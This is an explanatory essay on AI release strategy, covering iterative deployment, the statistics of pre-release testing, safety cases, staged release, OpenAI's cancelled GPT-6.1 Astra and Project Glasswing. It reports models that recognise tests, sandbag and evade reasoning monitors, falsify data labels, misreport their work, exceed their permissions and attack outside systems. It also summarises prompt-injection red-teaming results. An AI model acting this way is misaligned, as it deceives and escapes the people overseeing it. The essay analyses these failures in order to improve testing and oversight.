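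Collingridge's own remedy was to choose technologies that people can correct cheaply and quickly. For AI, that would favour keeping a model on the developer's computers over releasing its weights. It would also favour customers who keep enough trained staff to work without the model. If people can't withdraw a model or manage without it, learning early doesn't solve the dilemma, because they can no longer do much about the harm they discover.

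### What does waiting cost?

While a company holds back a model, people who would have benefited from it go without that benefit. Suppose a new model would help doctors prevent 1,200 deaths a year. A six-month delay would then mean 600 preventable deaths, but nobody could identify which patients would have lived. The victims of a bad launch can be identified, and their families can sue. Officials who fear blame may therefore give too much weight to the harms of release and too little to the harms of delay.

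Even the prospect of stricter rules can slow innovation. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, which found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% when it seemed possible that product liability law would be extended to them.

The example of the doctors exaggerates the harm of delay, though, because it assumes they have no AI while they wait. They would usually have the previous model. If it already helped them prevent 1,100 of the 1,200 deaths, the six-month delay would lead to 50 deaths instead of 600. That is still a serious loss, but extra testing is much more likely to justify it. When companies launch models within weeks of one another, delaying one by a month will often do most users little harm. The loss would be larger if every launch came six months late, because the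 public would always be six months behind.

Delay also gives a few insiders sole access to the most capable models, an advantage that nobody else can check. In October 2026, Sam Altman discussed how AI models had uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites (Cheeky Pint, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, 2026). Whoever has the strongest model learns about such flaws first and can decide whether to report or exploit them.

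This is a strong argument against secrecy, but it doesn't show that everyone should get the model. The company could announce what the model can do, let outsiders examine it, and give it first to the people who repair software. A general release would help those people too, but would help attackers at the same time.

### David Robinson's reply

The most thorough criticism of iterative deployment from inside OpenAI came from David Robinson, who published the essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company. He had helped draft its *Preparedness Framework* and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

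Robinson agreed that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, but he objected that the approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

The second half of this matters more, as simple arithmetic shows. If each launch has a 5% chance of a serious failure, a company with 12 launches has a 46% chance of at least one. A company can tolerate that if the failures are small. But if each generation of models doubles the damage from a failure, the company has to halve the chance of failure with every generation just to keep the expected harm constant. Even that won't be enough if some later failure would be too big to recover from. OpenAI is in effect relying on learning faster than the stakes rise, and Robinson thinks the stakes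 are rising faster.

Robinson's main evidence was the Hugging Face breach and what followed. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a rather sensational Chinese account of the essay, reports that the safeguards OpenAI strengthened after the breach soon failed again. A monitor raised an alert about a model in training but did not shut it down, and someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. He also doubted that a model with good scores on safety tests would behave well in real use, because models can now recognise tests.

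These examples show that OpenAI's corrections were incomplete. They don't show that failures are becoming more harmful overall, which would require a record of earlier models' failures measured in the same way. But such a trend is plausible, since a chatbot in 2023 could insult a journalist and agents in 2026 could break into another company's systems.

#### His remedies

Robinson proposed that AI companies learn from industries that already know how to manage dangerous technology, such as aviation and nuclear power. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" to prevent one person's mistake from causing a disaster. Robinson also wanted researchers to develop a science that can ensure models make safe choices when nobody is watching, before companies build significantly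 stronger systems. He thought the pressure to do this would have to come from outside the companies, and he favours government regulation.

OpenAI already says it borrows the idea of layered defences from aerospace and nuclear power. According to 华尔街见闻, Robinson replied, in effect, that the company lacks the people to put it into practice. He said that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns.

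Companies could address that complaint fairly easily by hiring, but the demand for a new science is much harder to meet. Nobody knows how long the research would take, and some of it may need access to the stronger models that Robinson wants companies to postpone. Taken literally, his proposal is a case for slowing development, which goes well beyond longer testing before each launch.

#### OpenAI's answer

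An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, reports that the company also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. OpenAI had cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra that same week after the model failed its safety tests.

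The cancelled launch is good evidence that OpenAI sometimes stops a release. But the company's answer doesn't address Robinson's main claim, that learning from failures requires failures. OpenAI had written in July that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour, and it concludes that companies need limited, monitored use to find what the tests miss. Robinson would say that a company that can't find the dangers before release shouldn't be building much stronger models yet.

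#### Sceptics and supporters

Josh Marshall, the editor of the news site Talking Points Memo, had mixed feelings about Robinson as a witness. In *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, he noted that Robinson isn't a programmer or data scientist, and that anyone who works at a company for three years may absorb its assumptions. He heard some of those assumptions in the way Robinson discussed intelligence and "rogue behavior". But Marshall found the case for regulation reasonable, whether advanced AI is inherently dangerous or the companies are simply sloppy.

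Robinson's job put him in a good position to see whether the company left enough time to deal with known problems, even though he has no engineering background. He would be a poor authority on whether a model secretly has its own aims.

Roon, a widely followed pseudonymous poster on X, called iterative deployment a great success. He was replying to Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who thought the approach might have made sense in the days of GPT-3, an earlier and much weaker model, but no longer did. Brundage had already criticised OpenAI's reasoning in March 2025, when he accused the company of rewriting its history and of favouring release unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

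Joshua Achiam, who had worked at OpenAI for almost nine years, agreed with Robinson's central criticism. He thought safety practices that had been adequate a year earlier could no longer prevent serious accidents.

Boaz Barak of OpenAI observed that aviation learned its safety lessons painfully, over decades of crashes. This supports learning from use, since one of Robinson's model industries owes its record partly to trial and error. But Barak added that AI is changing too fast for companies to learn that way. If he is right, they should copy the habits aviation ended up with, because they won't have time to discover them through their own disasters.

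### When does learning from use work?

Early release is defensible when the harm it may cause is limited, quickly noticed, and reversible, and when the company fixes the cause before its next release. If any of these conditions fails, the release may cause harm that the company can't repair with what it learns.

A flattering chatbot comes fairly close to meeting all four. Users noticed the flattery in the GPT-4o update within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update and promised to test for flattery in future. For most people the harm was bad advice in a few conversations. But withdrawing the update can't undo what somebody did on that advice, such as leaving a job or stopping a medicine. Subtle flattery would also be much harder to detect, because the people it affects tend to enjoy it, as the users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to.

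An agent with access to someone's email, bank account or files is riskier, and the risk depends heavily on how its developer and user set it up. The possible loss is small if the agent can only draft payments for a person to approve, but an agent that can send money may do so thousands of times before anyone looks. Permissions limit the harm only if the agent stays within them, which OpenAI's long-running model didn't always do.

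Agents' mistakes are also easy to miss. OpenAI took more than two months to discover that one of its models had spent a stranger's cryptocurrency. Some mistakes can't be undone even when someone spots them immediately. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission that its model had made against instructions, but other contestants, including Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7, had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. That leak was harmless and even useful to the contest, but if the model had published customers' medical records, nobody could have recalled them.

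OpenAI's record on the fourth condition is mixed. It repaired the long-running model's safeguards and built a monitor for the model before restoring access, but it didn't monitor the reasoning of the models that broke into Hugging Face. A company has to apply a lesson wherever the lesson is relevant, including to models it never intends to release.

A model that helps people make weapons fails most of the conditions. A biological attack could kill a very large number of people, and the harm from a pathogen that spreads has no natural limit. Someone planning an attack won't report that the model helped them, so the first sign of the fault may be the outbreak. The company can ban the user and tighten its filters, but it can't take back what the user learned, and it can't withdraw the model if it has published the weights.

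Companies can still learn how people try to misuse a model, without anybody dying, by studying the dangerous requests that their safeguards block. But a log of blocked requests doesn't include the ones that got through unnoticed. For this danger a company has to rely mainly on prevention. Wildavsky's own test also favors prevention here, since the danger is easy to foresee and refusing to help is an obvious precaution.

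### What do economists say about speed?

Economists have modelled a similar choice, although they usually study how fast society adopts a technology rather than when one company releases it. Their answers depend mostly on whether people can reverse adoption and whether they learn about the technology's dangers by waiting or by using it.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman consider an economy with many sectors, such as education and finance, that can each switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology is more productive and improves faster, but it may turn out to be dangerous. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back. In simplified form, a sector should adopt the technology now if

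G > r × q × L

where G is the extra benefit from using it this month, r is the chance that disaster strikes this month, q is the chance that the sector then can't switch back, and L is the total loss if it can't.

Suppose a technology brings a sector an extra $1 billion a month but has a 0.5% chance each month of causing a disaster. If a disaster happens and the sector is stuck with the technology, it loses $500 billion. With a 50% chance of being stuck, the expected loss is $1.25 billion a month, and the sector should wait. If turning back were easier, so that the chance of being stuck was only 10%, the expected loss would fall to $250 million a month, and the sector should go ahead.

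As months pass without a disaster, people have more reason to think the technology is safe, while the benefit of using it keeps growing. So the least dangerous sectors should adopt it first and the others should follow, slowly at first and then faster.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that, if a disaster would be very damaging, a technology that improves faster should generally spread more slowly. As the technology becomes more capable, it does more damage when it goes wrong. More of its value also lies in the future, so a short delay now loses relatively little. This contradicts the common intuition that rapid progress is a reason not to wait.

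Their formula is too favorable to early release in one respect. It assumes that a sector that can switch back does so as soon as disaster strikes and suffers no lasting damage. Real companies take time to notice a harm, and switching off a model doesn't undo any deaths that have already happened.

In another respect it is too harsh, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and asks what happens if people learn only from real use, and learn more when use is more widespread.

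Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but does harm of 3 in each if it is dangerous. Without any learning, it's worth using only if the chance that it is dangerous is below one in three. Now suppose that full use in the first period reveals whether it is dangerous, that people can abandon it if so, and that a benefit in the second period counts for nine-tenths as much as one in the first. At a 45% chance of danger, the first period brings an average loss of 0.35. But people will continue only if the technology has proved safe, which makes the second period worth 0.495 on average. The experiment is worth its cost, and it remains so up to about a 49% chance of danger. (The January 2024 draft of the paper gives a higher limit, apparently because of a misplaced minus sign.)

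If people can't abandon the technology, caution is worthwhile again. With the same numbers, immediate full use is best only if the chance of danger is below about 21%. At 30%, the best choice is to start at roughly 60% of full scale, which gives a fair chance of discovering any harm while limiting how much of it becomes permanent.

Gans therefore gives a good reason for releasing a model sooner, but only where people can both discover and reverse the harms. His argument also supports releasing it only as widely as needed to learn from its use. If a fault appears once in 10,000 conversations, as in the earlier example, the first 100,000 users would almost certainly reveal it, and adding another 100 million would mostly increase the number of people harmed.

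What a developer learns from an early release also has to affect its later decisions. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares full deployment, a limited pilot and waiting for a business that is considering AI. The pilot lets the business learn without committing, but it is valuable only because it improves the later decision. Likewise, releasing a model early adds little safety if the developer would launch the next one on the same date whatever it learned.

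Private companies will tend to move faster than either economic model recommends, because other people bear part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for a social network. They show that a government could correct this with taxes set separately for each sector. If such taxes aren't practical, they suggest banning the technology from the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk of disaster is low enough.

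## What can testing before release show, and what does it miss?

Some faults are too dangerous to discover by releasing a model, so a company has to find them in tests beforehand. Critics often demand "adequate" testing without defining it. One workable definition is that the tests would probably have exposed any fault common enough to matter. The rate that matters depends on how severe the harm is. Most people could tolerate a chatbot that is rude in one conversation out of 10,000, but not an agent that empties a customer's bank account that often.

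### How much does a clean test prove?

Suppose testers hold n conversations with a model and nothing goes wrong. If each conversation has a probability p of failure, the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about

3 / n

If testers run n tests and see no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the rate were any higher, the testers would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

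If 10,000 test conversations go by without a failure, the failure rate is below about 0.03%. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day could still have anywhere from no failures to about 30,000 a day, and the test can't show where in that range the number falls.

Testers need far more trials to find rarer faults. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in a million conversations, they need about 3 million. The service's users would run into the same fault about 100 times a day. To be confident of less than one failure a day, the company would need 300 million test conversations without a failure, which is as many as its users hold in three days.

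Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks with it. None of the model's responses received the most severe grade, which OpenAI reserves for misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan. By the rule of three, such behaviour occurs in fewer than about one task in 18,000. There could still be 55 cases a day at a company that runs a million similar tasks daily.

### What the rule assumes

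The rule of three works only if the trials are independent. Testers who write 100 prompts and reword each one 100 times will have 10,000 conversations. But if failure depends mostly on the underlying prompt, they learn little more than they would from 100 trials, and the limit rises from 0.03% to 3%. The grader must also recognise every failure, because missing half of them doubles the limit.

Above all, the tests have to resemble real use. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 1% of conversations that run past 200 messages, and one conversation in 500 is that long. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have 2,000 failures a day. Testers who always stop after 20 messages would see none of them, even if they held a billion conversations.

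Small differences between tests can greatly change the result. In OpenAI's own hacking test, Astra never attacked the forbidden target. The UK's AI Security Institute simulated a hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and Astra attacked outside systems in 60 of 499 runs. When the institute ruled out internet access more explicitly, the figure fell to 2 in 500.

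Apollo Research found something similar in a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, but in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained what harm false labels would do. The second result puts the rate below 0.015%, but only for that prompt, since the rate was more than ten times as high without the explanation. Six days after launching Astra, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

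Attackers are a further problem for testing because they choose their prompts and keep trying. The red-teaming firm Gray Swan tested Astra against 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads while it works. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a determined attacker can make far more than 15 attempts.

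### Estimating faults too rare to see

Researchers have looked for ways to avoid running millions of trials. An ordinary test records only whether a prompt produced a bad answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each prompt was to produce one, partly from the probabilities the model assigns to possible words. They could therefore identify a prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of failure without sending it a million times.

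They then looked at the riskiest prompts. As a sample of prompts grows, the highest probability in it tends to rise, and its logarithm shrinks by roughly the same factor with each tenfold increase in sample size. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting instructions for a chemical weapon, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk to two-thirds of its size, from −6 to −4. If the trend continues, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a chance of about one in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60.

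The researchers found that such forecasts could work for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, which could save a developer a lot of testing. They forecast behaviours including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts by the model to gain power. But the forecasts cover only prompts of the same kind as those tested, so they can't predict how the model will respond to other kinds of request.

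### Replaying real work

OpenAI tried to make its tests resemble actual use by replaying past tasks. Astra or Sol redid the last step of a task while another model imitated the software tools' responses, so that a mistake couldn't damage anything real.

To check how realistic the replays were, OpenAI's researchers gave a judge model each replay alongside the original and asked it to pick the original. It wrongly chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% that random guessing would produce.

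This makes the fall in serious flags, from 73 for Sol to 34 for Astra, some of the best evidence that Astra behaves better. But the counts are small, and if chance affected them independently, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Milder flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, but the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

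The researchers regenerated only the final turn, so they couldn't see how Astra would have handled a long task from the beginning. OpenAI's engineers also use the model differently from the public. OpenAI therefore treats the results mainly as evidence about the risk of using Astra inside the company.

### Hidden abilities and new situations

Testers can underestimate what a model can do. It may fail a hacking task because they gave it poor tools, too little time or a badly worded prompt, and a user who finds a better method will get a different result. A model might also underperform deliberately. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this, the model seemed able to evade monitors looking specifically for it. That doesn't mean Astra would show this behavior unprompted, but it makes a low score less reassuring.

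The version customers get may also differ from the checkpoint testers saw. OpenAI ran many of its behaviour tests without the safeguards used in the released product, which should make those results too pessimistic. Even an unchanged model can end up in a new product. On September 29, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added to the model's card an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

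Agents are especially hard to test because each action changes the situation they face next. If an agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of overstepping its instructions with each action, it has about a 10% chance of doing so at least once in a task of 1,000 actions.

Testing agents one at a time may not be enough either. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, says his research shows that the size of a group of agents can change the outcome. His comments appear in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, a collection of scientists' responses for journalists. OpenAI has started to test how agents interact. In one simulation, it filled a message board with instructions to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. Sol followed them 52% of the time. Astra never did, though it engaged with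 the board in 27% of runs. But OpenAI concedes that none of its measurements covers one user's agents contacting each other, which it had seen happen in internal testing.

### When the model recognises a test

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. In the replayed tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In Apollo's tests, the figure for Astra was 41.1%, or 50.6% at maximum reasoning effort.

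If a model recognises half of its tests and behaves perfectly in all of those, only 5,000 of 10,000 clean trials show how it behaves when it doesn't know it is being tested. If it recognises every test, none of them do. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found weren't substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment, because of the model's awareness of being tested and the short time Apollo had.

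OpenAI tried to correct for this problem by excluding the replayed tasks in which either model had written that it suspected a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Suspicion can also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that the test isn't real and nobody will get hurt.

A critical review on the forum LessWrong, *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, goes further and treats some of Astra's apparently better behaviour as a warning sign. That may be right about particular results, but no test could clear a model if every good result counted as a bad sign.

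### From a score to a decision

A release threshold is the test result or other evidence that a company requires before it will release a model. To set one, the company must choose a measure, a level, and what it will do if the model falls short. OpenAI's Critical rating for cybersecurity is a different kind of threshold. When Astra crossed it, OpenAI required stronger safeguards and then released the model.

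Suppose a company will release a model only if it gives harmful answers to at most 1% of a certain kind of request. It sends 1,000 requests and gets eight harmful answers, or 0.8%. That is below the limit, but with so few failures the true rate could still be 1.4%. If the company wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, it can accept no more than four harmful answers.

Retesting makes a lucky pass more likely. A model with a true failure rate of 1.5% has about a 12% chance of showing a failure rate of 1% or lower on this test. If the company tries five equally bad checkpoints and releases whichever passes, the chance that at least one passes is almost 50%. The company can avoid this by reserving some tests for the final decision and using each only once.

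The limit a model must meet before release is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. xAI's 2025 framework allowed release if Grok lied less than half the time on one test, and a more precise measurement wouldn't have made that limit sensible.

### Safety cases

Test scores alone can't establish that a whole product is safe, because somebody still has to explain why those scores are enough. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use. Its writers divide the overall claim into smaller ones, give evidence for each, and state their assumptions.

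*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make for an AI's safety: that the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe.

OpenAI can't argue that Astra is unable to do serious damage by hacking, because it rates the model Critical. It relies mainly on Astra's good behaviour, with monitoring as an additional safeguard. Setting out this argument as a safety case would expose a weakness that is easy to miss among dozens of scores. The evidence of good behaviour is weaker if the model recognises tests, and monitoring is weaker if the model reveals less of its reasoning. Both problems were worse with Astra than with Sol, and they might well occur together, because a model that concealed its intentions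 from testers would probably try to conceal them from monitors too.

The main drawback of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want to conclude that the product is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined the work on its safety case. A developer that has already announced a launch date could easily make the same mistake.

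### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026. On September 28 it called off the release because of what its researchers found in internal tests. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help.

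Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, meaning it wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", or staying within what the user has allowed. It would go ahead without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

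Jain said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The two are hard to separate because an agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is more useful to a customer, but some obstacles are safeguards meant to stop it.

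Tests are good at finding this kind of fault. If the old model misreported its work in 2% of runs and the new one did so in 4%, about 1,100 runs of each would usually reveal the difference. The cancellation is therefore strong evidence that pre-release tests can catch a fairly common fault, but it shows little about how well they would catch a one-in-a-million fault.

#### What outside scientists said

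Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told the Science Media Centre it was "great news" that companies were willing to stop a release. But he wanted independent oversight, so that these decisions wouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the cause, and asked for evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests.

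Denis Newman-Griffis, of the University of Sheffield, called the decision a small step and said government-led regulation was needed. Baronchelli found it peculiar that anyone was debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also said OpenAI hadn't released enough information to tell how likely this model was to cause harm.

Press reports of the cancellation named the two regressions but did not give their size or the passing score, so outsiders could tell that a threshold existed but not whether it was strict.

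### How did GPT-6.2 Astra pass?

OpenAI didn't abandon the whole GPT-6.1 generation. On October 26 it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. The addendum covers tests of whether the model respects restrictions and whether it deceives users. On November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation, the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol.

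*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the new system card, in which OpenAI reports that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving agents' work. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported what they had done. They were also easier to jailbreak, and OpenAI responded by adjusting what they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It was also the first model OpenAI released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement.

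The new model therefore seems to have avoided the regression in staying within its permissions, at least on average. Its honesty is harder to assess. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it reported its actions less honestly than GPT-6 Astra, and then released a successor that was also less forthcoming than GPT-6 Astra in one respect. There may be a good explanation, since leaving out an obstacle can be less serious than claiming to have done something that never happened, and the decline may have been smaller than GPT-6.1 Astra's. But the card's overview compares the new models only with GPT-6 Astra, not with the cancelled model, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed or whether OpenAI applied a different one.

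Mowshowitz thinks even equal scores are a bad sign, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve. This is plausible, since the newest models recognise tests much more often than earlier ones did. An agent that can do more by itself also has more chances to go wrong, so a constant failure rate per action would mean more failures per task.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the launch, describes safeguards besides testing: sealed environments during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misaligned behaviour after release. These measures matter most for the faults that tests miss. But to answer Barez's question about whether the improvement is real, OpenAI would have to publish the scores of GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests, including some that its researchers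 wrote after training both models.

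## How does staged release work, and where does it fail?

In a staged release, a company opens the model to a small group, watches what happens, and then decides whether to admit a bigger one. Testers who hold only 10,000 conversations will usually miss a fault that appears once in 100,000, but a staged release can catch it before it reaches most customers. Makers of ordinary software roll out updates in much the same way.

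### What can a company stage?

A company can start with a few customers it knows well, as OpenAI did with Astra. It can also hold back functions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's voice, or cap how many requests each customer may send. It can limit an agent's autonomy, for example by letting it only draft payments at first and send small ones itself a month later.

Fine-tuning and scaffolding are less visible but may matter more. Fine-tuning lets customers train a model further, and scaffolding is software that gives a model tools and keeps it working through long tasks. Either can bring out abilities the developer never tested, so it makes sense to withhold both at first, although customers with ordinary access can often build their own scaffolding. A company should release the weights last, if at all, because it can't take them back.

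Suppose a company gives a new coding agent to 500 firms. It might count how often the agent exceeds its permissions, how many jailbreaks succeed, and how many of these events its monitor misses. It could admit more firms after a month with no serious incident and fewer than one minor incident in 10,000 tasks. If a serious incident occurred or a jailbreak spread online, the company would roll back the release by restoring the previous model, switching off a function or shrinking the group. The company should set these criteria before the stage begins, because it will be tempted to explain away a bad result once thousands of customers are waiting.

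### A fault in one of 100,000 conversations

If the company opens the model in three stages, it can expect the following:

| Conversations in the stage | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | Practically 100% |

The first 10,000 conversations will probably look fine. The fault will almost certainly show up in the next million, where it will affect about ten people. If the company then repairs the model, it avoids about 1,000 failures in the next 100 million conversations.

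A small stage prevents more harm when the company is slow to react. After a full launch to 100 million conversations a day, the first failure would come within minutes. But if the company needed a day to notice the pattern and withdraw the model, the fault would affect about 1,000 people. A small stage would reduce the number affected during that day.

Smaller increases between stages also reduce how many failures an undetected fault can cause. By the rule of three, if 10,000 conversations pass without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to 300 failures in the next million. In general, if each stage is k times as large as the last, a fault that hasn't yet appeared could cause up to about 3k failures in the next stage. Growing tenfold instead of a hundredfold at each stage therefore lowers this figure from 300 to 30, but it takes longer, since the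 company needs four stages instead of two to get from 10,000 conversations to 100 million.

### When small stages don't help

Ten failures may be tolerable if the fault makes a chatbot rude, but if each one helps somebody release a dangerous pathogen, the company discovers the fault only by causing a disaster. The early stages will also probably miss very rare faults. A fault that appears once in a billion conversations has only about a 0.1% chance of appearing in the first two stages. Once the product handles 100 million conversations a day, that fault would appear about once every ten days.

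Staged release can miss harms that take longer to appear than a stage lasts. If a chatbot makes some people dependent on it over six months, a company that moves to the next stage after two weeks will see satisfied customers and miss the harm. Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT also went on for months.

Poor monitoring can hide even a fairly common fault. Suppose users or monitors notice only one failure in 50. If the stage of a million conversations produces ten failures, the company has about an 18% chance of receiving any reports. It will probably go ahead and learn of the fault from the 20 or so reports that follow the full release. A company can also monitor the wrong thing. OpenAI tried its flattering update to GPT-4o on a small group first, but it looked at whether those users liked the update, and they did.

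Early users may also teach a company little about misuse. A bank with a contract, for example, is unlikely to use a model to attack hospitals. A company that admits only trusted customers can learn how useful the model is and how often it makes mistakes, but it still needs red-teamers to find out what a criminal could do with it.

### GPT-2 and the theory of release

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 made the term "staged release" familiar in AI. In February 2019 the company announced a language model with 1.5 billion parameters but published only a version with 124 million, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November. OpenAI used the time between releases to look for misuse and to share the larger versions with outside researchers.

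By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell University had found that people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version with 774 million parameters, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. Other researchers had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought it was too unreliable to use alone.

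It's hard to tell whether the delay prevented any harm, because the lack of misuse might mean either that the caution worked or that the model was never very dangerous. The delay also became less effective in August, when two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full model. Training it took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's 2019 report on the GPT-2 release, later described a wider range of options in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). They run from fully closed systems through staged release, hosted access and API access (which lets other software send requests to the model) to downloadable and fully open systems. More open releases let outside researchers examine more of the system but leave the developer less power to prevent misuse. The gradient is useful because arguments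 about whether a model should be "open" or "closed" often ignore the options in between.

Toby Shevlane, then a researcher at Oxford, argued for the middle of the range in *Structured Access* (2022). He proposed that developers let people use a powerful model without giving them a copy, so that the developer can control what people use it for and prevent them from modifying it. This is now the normal arrangement for the strongest American models, and it has changed how staging works. OpenAI released GPT-2 in larger and larger sizes and could not recall any of them, whereas companies now mostly stage access to a single model, which they can withdraw.

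### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't release it to the public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. The company gave access to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and says that more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to groups that work on the security of open-source software. Anyone may read and reuse the code of such software, and volunteers maintain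 much of it.

The delay was meant to give defenders a head start on finding and repairing flaws before attackers had a comparable model, and to give Anthropic time to build better safeguards. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that no developer, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. The company expected many rivals to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

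Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. It released Claude Fable 5 instead, kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for a few partners, and has divided later versions the same way. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a page on a personal site, Fable 5.1 declines risky cybersecurity and life-science requests or passes them to a different Claude model, while Mythos 5.1 helps vetted users with more of them.

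#### Finding flaws and fixing them

Anthropic reported that within weeks its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Mozilla could fix them quickly because it was repairing its own code.

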